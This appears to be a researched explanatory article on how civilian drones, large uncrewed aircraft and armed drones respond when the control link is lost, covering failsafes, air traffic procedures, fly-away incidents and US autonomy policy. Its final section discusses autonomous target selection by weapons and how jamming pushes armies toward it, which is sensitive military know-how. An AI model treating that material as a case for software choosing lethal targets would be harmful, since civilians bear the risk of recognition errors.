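# What drones and autonomous weapons do when contact with the operator is lost

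## What is a civilian drone programmed to do when it loses its operator?

A drone, or uncrewed aircraft, flies without a pilot on board. A person on the ground usually directs it by radio, while an onboard computer keeps it stable and on course. Because radio connections sometimes fail, manufacturers and operators program a response before take-off, which the aircraft carries out when commands stop arriving. Most small civilian drones are programmed to fly back to the take-off point and land. A larger aircraft that shares airspace with airliners follows a route that its operator has agreed with air traffic control beforehand. Armed drones also have programmed responses, but they raise the further question of what the weapon may do.

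The control link is the data connection that carries the operator's commands to the aircraft and the aircraft's status back. Aviation documents call it the C2 link, for command and control. Lost link means that the operator has been unable to command the aircraft, or has not received its status, for longer than a set time. A failsafe is the aircraft's automatic response to lost link.

### The control link and how it fails

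The uplink carries commands to the drone, and the downlink carries back its position, battery level and often video. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), counts the failure of either one as lost link. Nobody can steer the drone without the uplink, but if only the downlink fails, commands may still get through. The pilot can't see a drone 10 km away, but can fly a nearby one by eye, as the training school Pilot Institute's *Lost Link Emergency Procedures* explains.

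Satellite navigation is separate from the control link. A GPS receiver calculates the drone's position from satellite signals, which use different frequencies from the control link, and either system can fail while the other works. A drone that loses its control link but still has a GPS position can fly itself home. If it loses GPS but keeps the link, the operator can usually fly it back manually. Losing both is harder to handle, and some drones carry cameras that let them estimate their own movement when this happens.

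Distance is the simplest cause of a lost link. In open air the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a drone twice as far away receives a quarter of the signal. Hills and buildings can block the signal at much shorter range. The link can also fail because an antenna breaks or the hand controller's battery runs out. Other transmitters on the same frequencies can interfere too, and drone operators have had little legal protection against this. When the US Federal Communications Commission opened a rulemaking on spectrum for drones in January 2023, no American spectrum was licensed exclusively for drone communications. Operators generally relied on unlicensed or experimental use, which gave them no right to protection from harmful interference, according to sUAS News' *FCC Starts Rulemaking on Licensed Spectrum for Unmanned Aircraft Use* (2023).

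Jamming means deliberately transmitting enough noise that a receiver cannot use the signal. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one, most often a false satellite position. Jamming the control link triggers the failsafe, and jamming satellite navigation removes the position that most failsafes depend on. Spoofing can be worse for a drone on its way home, because the drone keeps steering by a wrong position. This may cause a fly-away, in which the drone leaves its intended path and the operator cannot bring it back.

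### From a missed signal to a failsafe

The ground station and the aircraft exchange short messages at regular intervals, and each valid message restarts a timer. Missing one or two messages is routine, so the designer must decide how long a gap to tolerate. The most careful definitions come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flight. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a draft national document, copies ICAO's standard for the control link.

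Under that standard, an interruption is any temporary period when the link is unavailable or broken up, garbles messages, or delays them too much, as when commands arrive too late to fly by. An interruption starts a timer, the "lost C2 Link decision time", whose length depends on the airspace. If good service returns before the timer runs out, the flight continues as normal. If not, the system enters the lost-link state and the contingency procedure applies. Monitoring equipment at both ends has to alert the pilot when transmission or reception stops, or when the monitoring itself fails. Monitoring both ends makes sense because an aircraft can detect that commands have stopped but cannot directly detect that nobody is receiving its own transmissions.

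The standard requires the remote pilot to take a deliberate action to regain control only if the link returns after the aircraft has entered the lost-link state. This is because a link that has been down for a long time may well drop again, and an aircraft that switched back and forth between the pilot's commands and its stored route would be hard to follow. Controllers may also have already moved other traffic out of the way of the stored route.

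Skydio (2024), an American manufacturer, describes what its small X10 camera drone does when it loses its link to the operator. The video often deteriorates or the controls lag before the link drops, and Skydio advises pilots to fly towards better signal when this happens. If the link drops, the ground controller shows an alert, the drone tries to reconnect, and a timer starts, with a length chosen by the operator. Until the timer expires, a drone under manual control hovers, and one carrying out an automated task continues it. The drone then either returns and lands automatically or keeps hovering, depending on what the operator selected before the flight.

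The operator chooses whether the X10 navigates home by GPS or by its cameras, how fast it flies and how high it climbs first, measured either from the take-off point or from its current height. The drone returns to a home point if the operator set one, otherwise to the last place where it was tracking a subject, or to the take-off point if it tracked nothing. If the operator has been tracking a moving vehicle and hasn't set a home point, the drone could return to somewhere other than where he is waiting.

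The length of the timeout is a compromise. A very short timeout sends the drone home every time it passes behind a tree, but a long one leaves it in the air without an operator, using up the battery it needs to return.

### Which response is safest

Return-to-home, in which the drone flies itself back to a stored point and lands, suits a drone that knows its position, has a clear path and has enough battery. Flying back towards the transmitter often restores contact on the way, and the landing point is a place somebody has already looked at. Return-to-home goes wrong if any of the three conditions isn't met. For example, climbing to a safe height helps a drone clear tall buildings, but can make it hit a bridge if it is underneath one.

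Loitering means hovering or circling at a set place while waiting for the link to come back. This is the best choice for a short outage in empty airspace, because nothing irreversible happens. But loitering doesn't move a drone out from behind a hill that is blocking the signal, and it uses battery, so it needs a time limit and a next action for when the limit is reached.

Landing on the spot is meant for a drone that cannot get home because its battery is too low or it has lost its position as well as its link. This is a minor inconvenience over an empty field, but it destroys the drone over water and may kill someone over a motorway. The choice therefore depends on what the operator knows about the ground along the whole route.

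Continuing the planned route is sometimes the most cautious option. If the gap in coverage is known and short, flying on restores the link. The destination may also be closer than home. The case for continuing is stronger when the drone is flying among other traffic, because everyone nearby already expects it to keep going and a sudden turn would be dangerous.

Flight termination means deliberately ending the flight, for example by cutting the motors, so that the aircraft comes down in a limited area. It usually wrecks the aircraft. It is the safest response only where further flight endangers more people than the fall does, as when an aircraft that nobody can recover is heading for a town. The FAA's 2016 notice requires termination if a lost link cannot be re-established. It also calls for choosing termination points before the flight, so that nobody has to find empty ground in a hurry.

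### What the return flight costs in battery

Wind is what most often upsets a return that looked safe on paper. Assume a drone 2 km from home, a timeout of 30 seconds during which it hovers, and an airspeed of 15 metres per second. These are invented figures for the sake of the arithmetic, which leaves out the climb and the landing:

time to get home = timeout + distance ÷ (airspeed − headwind)

In still air that gives 30 + 2,000 ÷ 15, or about 163 seconds. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second, the drone's ground speed falls to 5 metres per second and the time rises to 30 + 2,000 ÷ 5, or 430 seconds, more than two and a half times as long.

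A multirotor drone uses a lot of power just to stay in the air, so flying time is a reasonable measure of energy use. Suppose the operator had kept five minutes of battery in reserve, nearly twice what the drone would need in still air. In the headwind, the drone would hover for 30 seconds, fly for 270 and run out of power 650 metres short of home. The operator could easily miss this risk because the same wind helped the drone on the way out. It covered the 2 km in 80 seconds, and the battery reading was still high when it arrived.

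So the reserve has to be based on the strongest headwind expected at the return height, where the wind is often stronger than at the launch site. Shortening the timeout saves seconds at best. A faster return setting saves more time. At 20 metres per second, the same trip against the same wind takes 230 seconds, although faster flight also draws more power. A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second can't get home against a headwind of the same speed, so landing early at a place chosen in advance is better than trying.

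### Why air traffic controllers need to know in advance

Many small drones fly low, outside controlled airspace, and no air traffic controller handles them. Controllers keep larger drones apart from other aircraft by telling pilots where to go, but a drone that has lost its link cannot take instructions. The controller has to move the other aircraft instead, which requires knowing where, when and at what height the drone will turn. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a graduate project for the research organisation MITRE, reported that manufacturers and operators each used their own lost-link procedures, which made the flights less predictable.

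A drone's transponder alerts air traffic controllers to a lost link by sending the four-digit code 7400 to their displays. According to *Squawk 7400*, by the tracking service Flightradar24, the code for radio failure, 7600, implies that a pilot can still see and control the aircraft, whereas 7400 means that no human is in control. Under the FAA's standing instructions to controllers, in *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, a controller who sees 7400 is to look up the aircraft's lost-link procedure, coordinate so that the aircraft can carry it out, and tell a supervisor when feasible. If the aircraft departs from its programmed procedure, the controller follows the provisions for emergencies.

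The 2016 notice lists the minimum contents of a lost-link procedure: the route the aircraft will fly, the points where it will orbit, its altitudes, how the pilot and controllers will communicate, and termination points in case nobody can recover it. The FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* requires the procedure to appear in the operator's certificate of waiver or authorization, the document that permits the flight, and requires controllers to have the information in its simplest form. If the certificate doesn't cover lost link and fly-aways, local letters of agreement should.

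The certificates followed no standard format, and a controller might not find the relevant page in time, according to Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*. Their FAA study tested a remedy in the busy airspace around airports, where crewed aircraft already follow published departure, arrival and approach procedures. The researchers added lost-link routes to procedures of the same kind. Five groups of two controllers, recruited from approach-control facilities across the country, worked through twelve scenarios plus a baseline for each of three phases of flight. The drone lost its link during departure, arrival or cruise. The controllers rated the lost-link procedures as effective, and the researchers concluded that published routes were a workable way to convey them. Airports could differ, for instance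 on whether the aircraft makes a holding turn before going back, as long as each airport was consistent.

The simulation included only ten controllers, and their task was easier in one respect because the simulated pilots could always talk to them normally. On some real aircraft, the pilot talks to air traffic control through the aircraft over the control link, so losing the link also cuts off that conversation. The UAS in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an FAA advisory group of officials and industry representatives, recommended in its *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019) that flight plans include the control station's telephone number. It also called for standard lost-link procedures and software that shows controllers the lost-link route.

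The companion experiment tested timing at the higher altitudes where aircraft cruise between airports. For a second report, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) put en route controllers at simulated workstations and varied two delays. The first, 1 or 4 minutes, ran from the appearance of code 7400 until the controller learned the drone's intended route. The second, 2 or 4 minutes, ran from then until the drone's first turn off its original flight plan. Controllers received the route on paper, by voice from the drone's pilot, or automatically on the screen.

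Controllers said they could wait up to 4 minutes for the route but preferred to wait 1, and they strongly preferred to receive it automatically. They wanted at least 4 minutes between receiving the route and the aircraft's turn, and more if possible. The researchers advised that controllers receive lost-link information within 2 minutes and that the aircraft not turn for at least 4 minutes after that, particularly when controllers have no automated help.

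The 4-minute figure has stronger support than the 2-minute limit. It is based on opinion and on the observation that when the turn came after 2 minutes, many controllers had not yet entered the new route into the computer system. The 2-minute limit is a reasonable judgement given what the controllers preferred, but the study tested only a shorter and a longer delay.

The right failsafe also depends on where the aircraft is. A camera drone that turns for home after 30 seconds is doing what its owner wants. If an aircraft at cruising altitude did the same, it would turn before the controller knew where it was going. En route controllers would rather it flew straight on for 4 minutes, even though that takes it about 25 km further from home at an assumed 200 knots. Earlier FAA research, which Thompson and colleagues summarise in the airport study, found that controllers cared more about knowing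 the procedure than about which procedure it was.

RTCA, a US standards body, has since written guidance along these lines. Its document DO-400 starts from the principle that an aircraft's behaviour should be predictable, and covers every phase from taxiing to the end of the landing roll, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*. An engineer from Reliable Robotics who worked on DO-400 says the aim is behaviour that other pilots and controllers can trust without knowing the aircraft's type or operator. This would replace the lengthy waivers in which the FAA has documented procedures for each aircraft. DO-400 is not binding by itself, and would become official guidance only if the FAA adopted it.

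### The rules as they stand

Most commercial drones in the United States fly under the FAA's Part 107 rules and must stay within the operator's sight unless the agency grants an individual waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace these waivers with a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, and it later reopened the comment period with *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The final rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

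Under the proposed Part 108, staff would issue high-level commands through automated systems and would not fly the aircraft directly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups objected to this. Because the aircraft would already be flying itself, losing the link would mainly take away the operator's power to change the plan. The proposal requires "adequate communications coverage" but sets no technical thresholds. *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, published by the trade publication Autonomy Global, criticizes this omission and suggests that the FAA require the link to be available more than 99% of the time.

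British air traffic controllers have recognised 7400 as an emergency code since 7 May 2026, under the UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026). Operators who fly beyond visual line of sight in controlled airspace must brief the affected control units on the lost-link route before the flight. If the link comes back, the pilot coordinates any further manoeuvres with those units. If an aircraft showing 7400 leaves the briefed route, or the controller has no information about its flight, the controller treats it as an unknown aircraft. The CAA concedes that the routes are particular to each operation and "may be complex". A standard procedure, which ICAO is working on, would solve that problem.

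When ICAO's Council adopted the standard for the control link in 2021, including its decision time and deliberate handback, it set an applicability date of 26 November 2026. The accompanying operating rules are running late. In April 2026, Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, told the international federation of controllers' associations that ICAO's expert panel had approved all its remaining packages of standards, but that there was a proposal to postpone the part on drone operations to November 2030. Numerical values for link performance were still in development. Diotalevi thought it quite possible that drones would need wider spacing from other traffic, especially near airports, because of the delay the link introduces. He also said that a lost-link aircraft is not fully predictable, because its collision-avoidance system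 stays on and may turn it away from anything that comes close, including a military aircraft sent to intercept it.

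## Why do some drones fly away instead?

Some drones fly away because the failsafe for a lost link never starts, or does nothing to bring the aircraft back. The drone then keeps flying until somebody regains control or the power runs out, so it needs a separate way to end the flight. In other cases, return-to-home runs as designed but uses wrong information, such as a false satellite position, and takes the drone somewhere else. Guarding against a false position requires a second way to determine where the drone is.

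### When nothing brings the drone back

A software fault can stop the failsafe from running. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to base but flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington (FlightGlobal, 2010). It flew about 23 miles (37 km) at 2,000 feet with no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from Washington.

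The operators switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed the helicopter. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and developed a software correction. The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but ordinary flying is a poor test of software that runs only after the link is lost.

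In 2017 the US Army lost a Shadow, a 450-pound surveillance drone, for nine days. Soldiers launched it from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January and lost the link almost immediately. The Army searched for it without success and concluded that it had probably broken up nearby. On 9 February a hiker found it in a tree near Denver, after a flight of about 630 miles, the military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported. The Shadow's official range is 77 miles because that is how far its control link reaches, but it can fly for nine hours. Radar followed it for about 400 miles in 5 hours and 10 minutes, and at that speed the whole flight would take a little over 8 hours.

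Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for uncrewed systems, told the newspaper that the emergency programming might have failed and that the drone had probably kept flying on its last heading. That can't fully explain the flight, because the radar track shows a sharp turn north in New Mexico. The Army withheld details while it investigated.

On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission in Afghanistan. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed American aircraft brought it down in the remote north, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relays a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that a fighter's missile destroyed the engine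 before the drone reached Tajikistan. The operator regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountainside.

The Air Force announced an investigation but gave no reason at the time for the loss of control or for the Reaper's course. Even a completed investigation may not find the cause. Investigators attributed a Predator drone's crash in September 2017 to a lost link that the crew could not re-establish "for unknown reasons", according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED*.

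### The Goodwood accident

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a civilian case in much more detail. On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda demonstrated a 95 kg prototype of a racing aircraft to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. About 65 seconds after take-off, the pilot lost control. The aircraft had no satellite navigation, so it had no return-to-home function. If it lost its link, it was programmed to level itself and hold the last throttle setting to give the pilot time to reconnect.

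The aircraft was climbing when the pilot lost control, so it kept climbing until the battery ran down. It reached about 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, then fell into a wheat field 875 m from the take-off point and 40 m from occupied houses, according to the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021). Nobody was hurt.

The only backup was a kill switch that let a crew member cut the motors from a laptop. It had its own battery and radio frequency, but it still had to receive a command by radio. The switch sent nothing back, so the crew could not tell whether it was in contact until they needed it. They had checked before take-off that it worked, but had never surveyed its signal across the display area. When the crew member tried to use it, it had no effect.

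Alauda had wired the switch so that the motors would keep running if the switch failed. This prevented a faulty switch from crashing a working aircraft, but it also hid the fault. The AAIB preferred the opposite wiring, since a crash inside an empty display area is less dangerous than a fly-away. It also concluded that cutting the motors automatically as soon as the link failed would have been safer.

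The aircraft carried no flight recorder, and the investigators could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control. Alauda held its own inquiry and blamed a frequency conflict, probably due to incorrect radio settings. The pilot's transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power the company had used in Australia, although the AAIB expected this to be enough for the display. The control electronics also came from a second aircraft that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected them since.

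The AAIB made 15 safety recommendations, including calls for radio surveys, data recorders and minimum standards for safety systems. Alauda introduced a formal system for managing safety, and the aviation regulator hired an inspector with a background in airworthiness.

This accident stayed local because the drone's battery lasted at most eight minutes. In May 2020, a 25 kg experimental aircraft flew away from its operators in Latvia with enough fuel to fly for 90 hours at about 70 km/h, or 6,300 km in still air. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport during the search. The aircraft turned up in a forest 13 days later.

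### When the failsafe follows wrong information

Many drones store their satellite position at take-off as the home point. If the receiver hasn't yet found an accurate position, the stored point may be wrong. If the operator launches from a boat, the home point stays at the launch position while the boat moves on. The drone then flies to the wrong place, and no alarm sounds because every sensor is working.

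A compass error is harder to picture. Satellite navigation gives a hovering drone's position but not the direction it is facing, so the drone also needs a compass, which nearby steel or electric currents can disturb. Suppose the software keeps turning the drone towards home but never detects the compass error. Without wind:

speed towards home = airspeed × cos(compass error)

A compass error of 30 degrees reduces the drone's speed toward home by only 13%, and the drone still gets there along a curve. At 90 degrees it circles the home point without getting closer, and beyond 90 degrees it moves away. Software can detect the error by comparing the compass with the drone's movement as measured by satellite navigation, but it must then respond without a reliable heading.

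A drone with a navigation fault may hand control back to the pilot, but this fails if the pilot doesn't notice. In a case the AAIB reported in July 2020, a DJI Matrice M600 had a "GPS Compass" error and switched to manual flight. By the time the pilot realised it wasn't responding to the return-to-home command, the drone was out of sight. It drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house and fell into the garden. The AAIB recommended that commercial operators practise for emergencies and keep up their manual flying skills.

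A drone that has lost satellite navigation can also drift like this, because it can stay level but may be unable to hold its position. Even with perfect position data, a drone is carried backwards by a headwind faster than its airspeed.

Spoofing pushes a drone off course in the direction opposite to the error in its reported position. If the false signal places the drone 3 km east of its true position, the autopilot corrects by steering west. The drone ends up 3 km west of its intended route while its instruments show it on course.

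A failsafe can also start at the wrong moment. In September 2020, an MQ-9 was rolling down a runway in Kuwait after landing when another crew tried to launch a second MQ-9 on the same frequency. The first aircraft lost its link, and its lost-link procedure started on the ground, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2021). The aircraft veered off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage.

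### Drones that crossed borders in 2025 and 2026

Dozens of drones from Ukraine's long-range attacks on northwestern Russia have ended up in neighbouring countries. According to the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Russia relies heavily on jamming and spoofing for defence, which can divert drones across a border. Officials describe a failure of navigation, not of the control link.

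Estonian officials gave this explanation for a wreck found in August 2025. The head of Estonian military intelligence said that Russia was jamming to protect its own strategic sites and was not targeting Estonia (TVP World, 2025). After a drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant on 25 March 2026, the commander of the Estonian forces said that Russian electronic warfare had "likely been effective to some extent" (ERR News, *EDF commander*).

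Days later, two drones crashed in Finland. The broadcaster DW reported that Finnish police identified one as a Ukrainian AN196 and destroyed it in a controlled detonation, and Ukraine apologised. According to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones* (2026), Finland later identified the drones as Chaika decoys, cheap aircraft that Ukraine uses to draw Russian air-defence fire.

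NATO and national forces have shot down some of the stray drones. A Romanian F-16 destroyed one over Estonia on 19 May, amid heavy Russian jamming and spoofing, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). Another was shot down after entering Latvia from Belarus on 14 August, "most likely" influenced by Russian electronic warfare, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026). In one night in November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states and set off alerts telling people to take shelter, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

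Interference is a plausible explanation for most of these cases, but the officials are largely inferring it from the conditions at the time. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that route programming errors and damage from Russian air defences were also possible causes, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He said there was no confirmed explanation for the drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. A flight log could settle a case like this by showing whether the drone's recorded position matched its radar track. The two would match if the route had been entered wrongly.

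### How often it happens

Herem's figures come closest to giving a rate. Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times between March and late November 2026, while Ukraine used "thousands" against targets in Russia near Estonia. If that means at least 2,000, no more than about 2% are known to have strayed into Estonia. The true share that went off course must be higher, because some will have strayed elsewhere or crashed first, and Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently. The figure also describes drones flying into deliberate interference, so it is of little use to civilian operators.

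Civilian figures mostly count owners or accidents. The UK regulator publicised research in 2019 which found that 26% of drone owners had lost a drone. Battery loss, poor signal or a technology failure accounted for 51% of the losses, and pilot error for about a quarter. Not all of these were fly-aways, since a drone stuck in a tree with a flat battery also counts as lost. The AAIB notes that five of the seven drone investigations in one of its 2020 bulletins involved a loss of control that ended in a fly-away or a crash. It also cites 16 losses of control with one type of drone in 20 months. The chance of a fly-away on a given flight can't be calculated from either AAIB figure, because neither comes with the number of flights or hours flown.

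### What the safeguards cover

A geofence is a virtual boundary that the drone's software keeps it from crossing. It can stop a drone that the pilot steers the wrong way by mistake, or one returning to an incorrect home point outside the permitted area. But it usually relies on the same satellite position as return-to-home, so a spoofed drone can cross the real boundary while its software calculates that it is still inside. A fault in the flight software may disable the geofence along with the failsafe.

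An independent termination system is meant for those cases. It needs its own receiver and power supply, and a way to stop the motors that doesn't go through the main flight computer. A separate frequency isn't enough if the system still needs a radio command to act, as Goodwood showed. The system can instead end the flight automatically when the termination signal disappears, but then every false alarm destroys an aircraft.

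The ground below also has to be clear, over a larger area than the operator may expect. Ignoring air resistance, the distance that the drone covers after a failure is:

distance = speed × (reaction time + falling time)

The aircraft at Goodwood would take about 2 seconds to fall from the 20-metre height limit if its motors stopped. European guidance allows another 2 seconds for somebody to react. At the permitted 11 metres per second, the aircraft would travel about 44 metres in that time and land just inside the 45-metre safety buffer. It reached 25 metres per second during the display, and at that speed it would travel about 100 metres. The spectators' platform was 75 metres from the edge of the display area. A parachute that opens when the motors stop would soften the impact, but the wind could carry the aircraft further.

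A shutdown function can itself cause a crash. In March 2025, a Phoenix Wings Orca drone shut down in flight near Coventry and fell into woodland. A second AAIB investigation found that a safety pilot's controller was still set to "disarm" at take-off, and that this and a software bug together caused the shutdown.

Navigation without satellites deals with jamming and spoofing more directly. Cameras can track the ground or match it to a stored map, and motion sensors can estimate how far the drone has travelled since its last reliable position. Cameras work poorly in fog, in darkness and over open water, and the motion estimate becomes less accurate over time. The software also has to recognise a false satellite position before it can switch to another source. These methods don't correct a wrong home point or help a drone against a strong wind.

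## What does an armed drone do when its operator is cut off?

An armed drone that loses contact with its operator follows instructions people gave it before the flight. It may fly home, circle without firing, disarm or destroy itself, finish an attack on a target a person had already chosen, or search for a target and attack it. US policy rules out none of these, but most weapons that can choose their own targets need senior officials' approval. Jamming in Ukraine has made the choice of instructions more urgent, because an enemy with a jammer can easily defeat a drone that always abandons its mission when it loses contact.

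### From flying home to finding a target

An armed drone that loses contact can lock its weapons and either return or loiter, as a civilian drone would. This suits large drones such as the Reaper, which can fly for many hours and land on a runway. It also ensures that software alone never decides to attack someone. The military disadvantage is that an enemy can stop an attack by jamming the link, and a drone circling within range of air defences may soon be shot down.

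A small drone built to crash into its target usually can't land safely, and its crew won't want it back with a live warhead. It can disarm itself so that the warhead doesn't explode when it hits the ground, but this leaves explosives there, and the enemy may recover a working drone to study. Self-destructing on a timer avoids both problems, but the drone may explode over a village.

A drone needs onboard terminal guidance to finish an attack without a link. The operator marks an object in the video, and software follows it from one image to the next and keeps steering towards it even if the link drops. The designer also has to decide whether the drone breaks off the attack or searches again when smoke or a tree hides the target. The wider it searches, the more likely it is to choose a different vehicle that resembles the target.

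A drone that searches for its own target works from a description instead of being assigned a particular object. A commander sets the area, the time limit and the kind of target, and the software checks what the sensors pick up against the description. Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters, has worked roughly like this for decades. Radar signals are fairly distinctive, but it's much harder to tell an army truck from a civilian one, or a fighter from a farmer.

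### Why it matters who chose the target

Nobody can call off the attack once contact is lost, whether the drone is finishing an attack or searching for a target. If it is finishing an attack, a person has already looked at that particular object and its surroundings and decided to strike it, and a tracking error will usually send the drone into something close to the chosen target. If it is searching, the person has approved only a description, and software identifies what matches it. A recognition error can then lead to an attack on anything in the search area, and every drone with the same software may repeat it.

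The Pentagon draws its main distinction in the same place. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

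*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions don't settle whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An operator with a working link could look at the tanks again and choose, but if the link is lost, the software has to determine which tanks belong to the original group, which is very close to selecting targets.

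The distinction also has critics. The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) objected that the original directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons, including those meant to kill people, without special approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of the weapon. If such software proposes a target and an operator approves it after a glance, the drone is classified as semi-autonomous, although the operator may have contributed little. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an operator who takes the time to look can notice an ambulance beside the tank. How well it protects civilians, however, depends on how well the operator chooses.

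### Twenty seconds and thirty minutes

Assume a drone that flies at 20 metres per second and loses its link 400 metres from a target that its operator has selected. It then flies without a possible human abort for:

400 ÷ 20 = 20 seconds

A second drone loses its link and searches for 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds. That is 90 times as long.

In 20 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 metres, enough to step out of a house and reach the target. A soldier can surrender in that time. A car at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres, so a vehicle that was out of view when the operator chose the target could be next to it at impact. Artillery already carries this risk, because a crew can't call back a shell.

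In 30 minutes the same car covers 25 km. An army unit can leave the area and a convoy of refugees can enter it. A ceasefire may begin, or the commander may learn that the intelligence behind the attack was wrong. The drone could fly 36 km in that time. If its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide and never looks at the same ground twice, it would inspect about 7 square kilometres, and it could mistake any vehicle or person there for a target. So the difference in risk could be greater or smaller than 90 to 1, depending on how many people are in the area and how well the software distinguishes them from targets.

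The 20 seconds also depend on how far the drone is from its target when the link fails. If it is 4 km away, it flies without an operator for 200 seconds, and the search lasts only nine times as long as that. A rule that lets drones finish attacks should therefore limit how far or how long they may fly after losing the link.

### How jamming encourages autonomy

A jammer near the target disrupts the link most at the end of the flight. As the drone approaches and descends, the jamming gets stronger and the operator's signal gets weaker or is blocked by terrain. The link therefore often fails after the operator has chosen the target but before the drone reaches it.

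Suppose, for illustration, a unit sends ten drones at ten vehicles, and jamming cuts the link to six of them during the final approach. If the other four hit and the six abort, the unit scores four hits. If terminal guidance brings three of the six to their targets, the total rises to seven. This gain doesn't require any drone to choose a target, so it justifies terminal guidance but not letting a drone search for its own target. The military case for searching is that it lets a drone attack targets that nobody could see or mark before the link failed.

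Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb. It later said that some of the drones had lost their signal, continued along planned routes with the help of AI, and exploded on reaching their designated targets. This is the attacker's account, and it doesn't show how many drones would have hit their targets without the AI.

Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same month that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Engineers who examine a captured V2U can identify its computer and perhaps recover its software, but they can't tell how often V2Us have chosen their own targets in combat, or how often they have chosen wrongly. Tan discusses Spiderweb, the V2U and the Turkish Kargu-2, which was the subject of a similar dispute earlier. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used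 Kargu-2s programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. The experts did not establish that a disconnected drone had killed anybody, and the manufacturer says that an operator has to order the attack.

Both armies in Ukraine also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable unwinds from a spool during the flight and carries video and commands as pulses of light, which a radio jammer can't disturb. The operator can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment, and can steer by the video instead of satellite navigation. But the spool adds weight, the cable's length limits the range, and the cable can snag or break. If it breaks, the operator loses contact, so the drone still needs a failsafe.

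Fibre-optic drones weaken the argument that jamming leaves an army no alternative to autonomy, because soldiers use them in large numbers for short-range attacks. The argument is stronger for long-range attacks and for swarms, where cables would be impractical and there may not be enough operators.

### The American rule for lost communications

The clearest rule comes from the first version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected, which meant they could finish an attack but not start a new one. An administrative revision in 2017 left this wording unchanged.

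The 2023 version, which is often cited for this rule, no longer contains the sentence. The main differences that bear on a lost link are these:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not attack targets that no authorised operator selected | No specific rule, but any weapon with an autonomous mode loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons |
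| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
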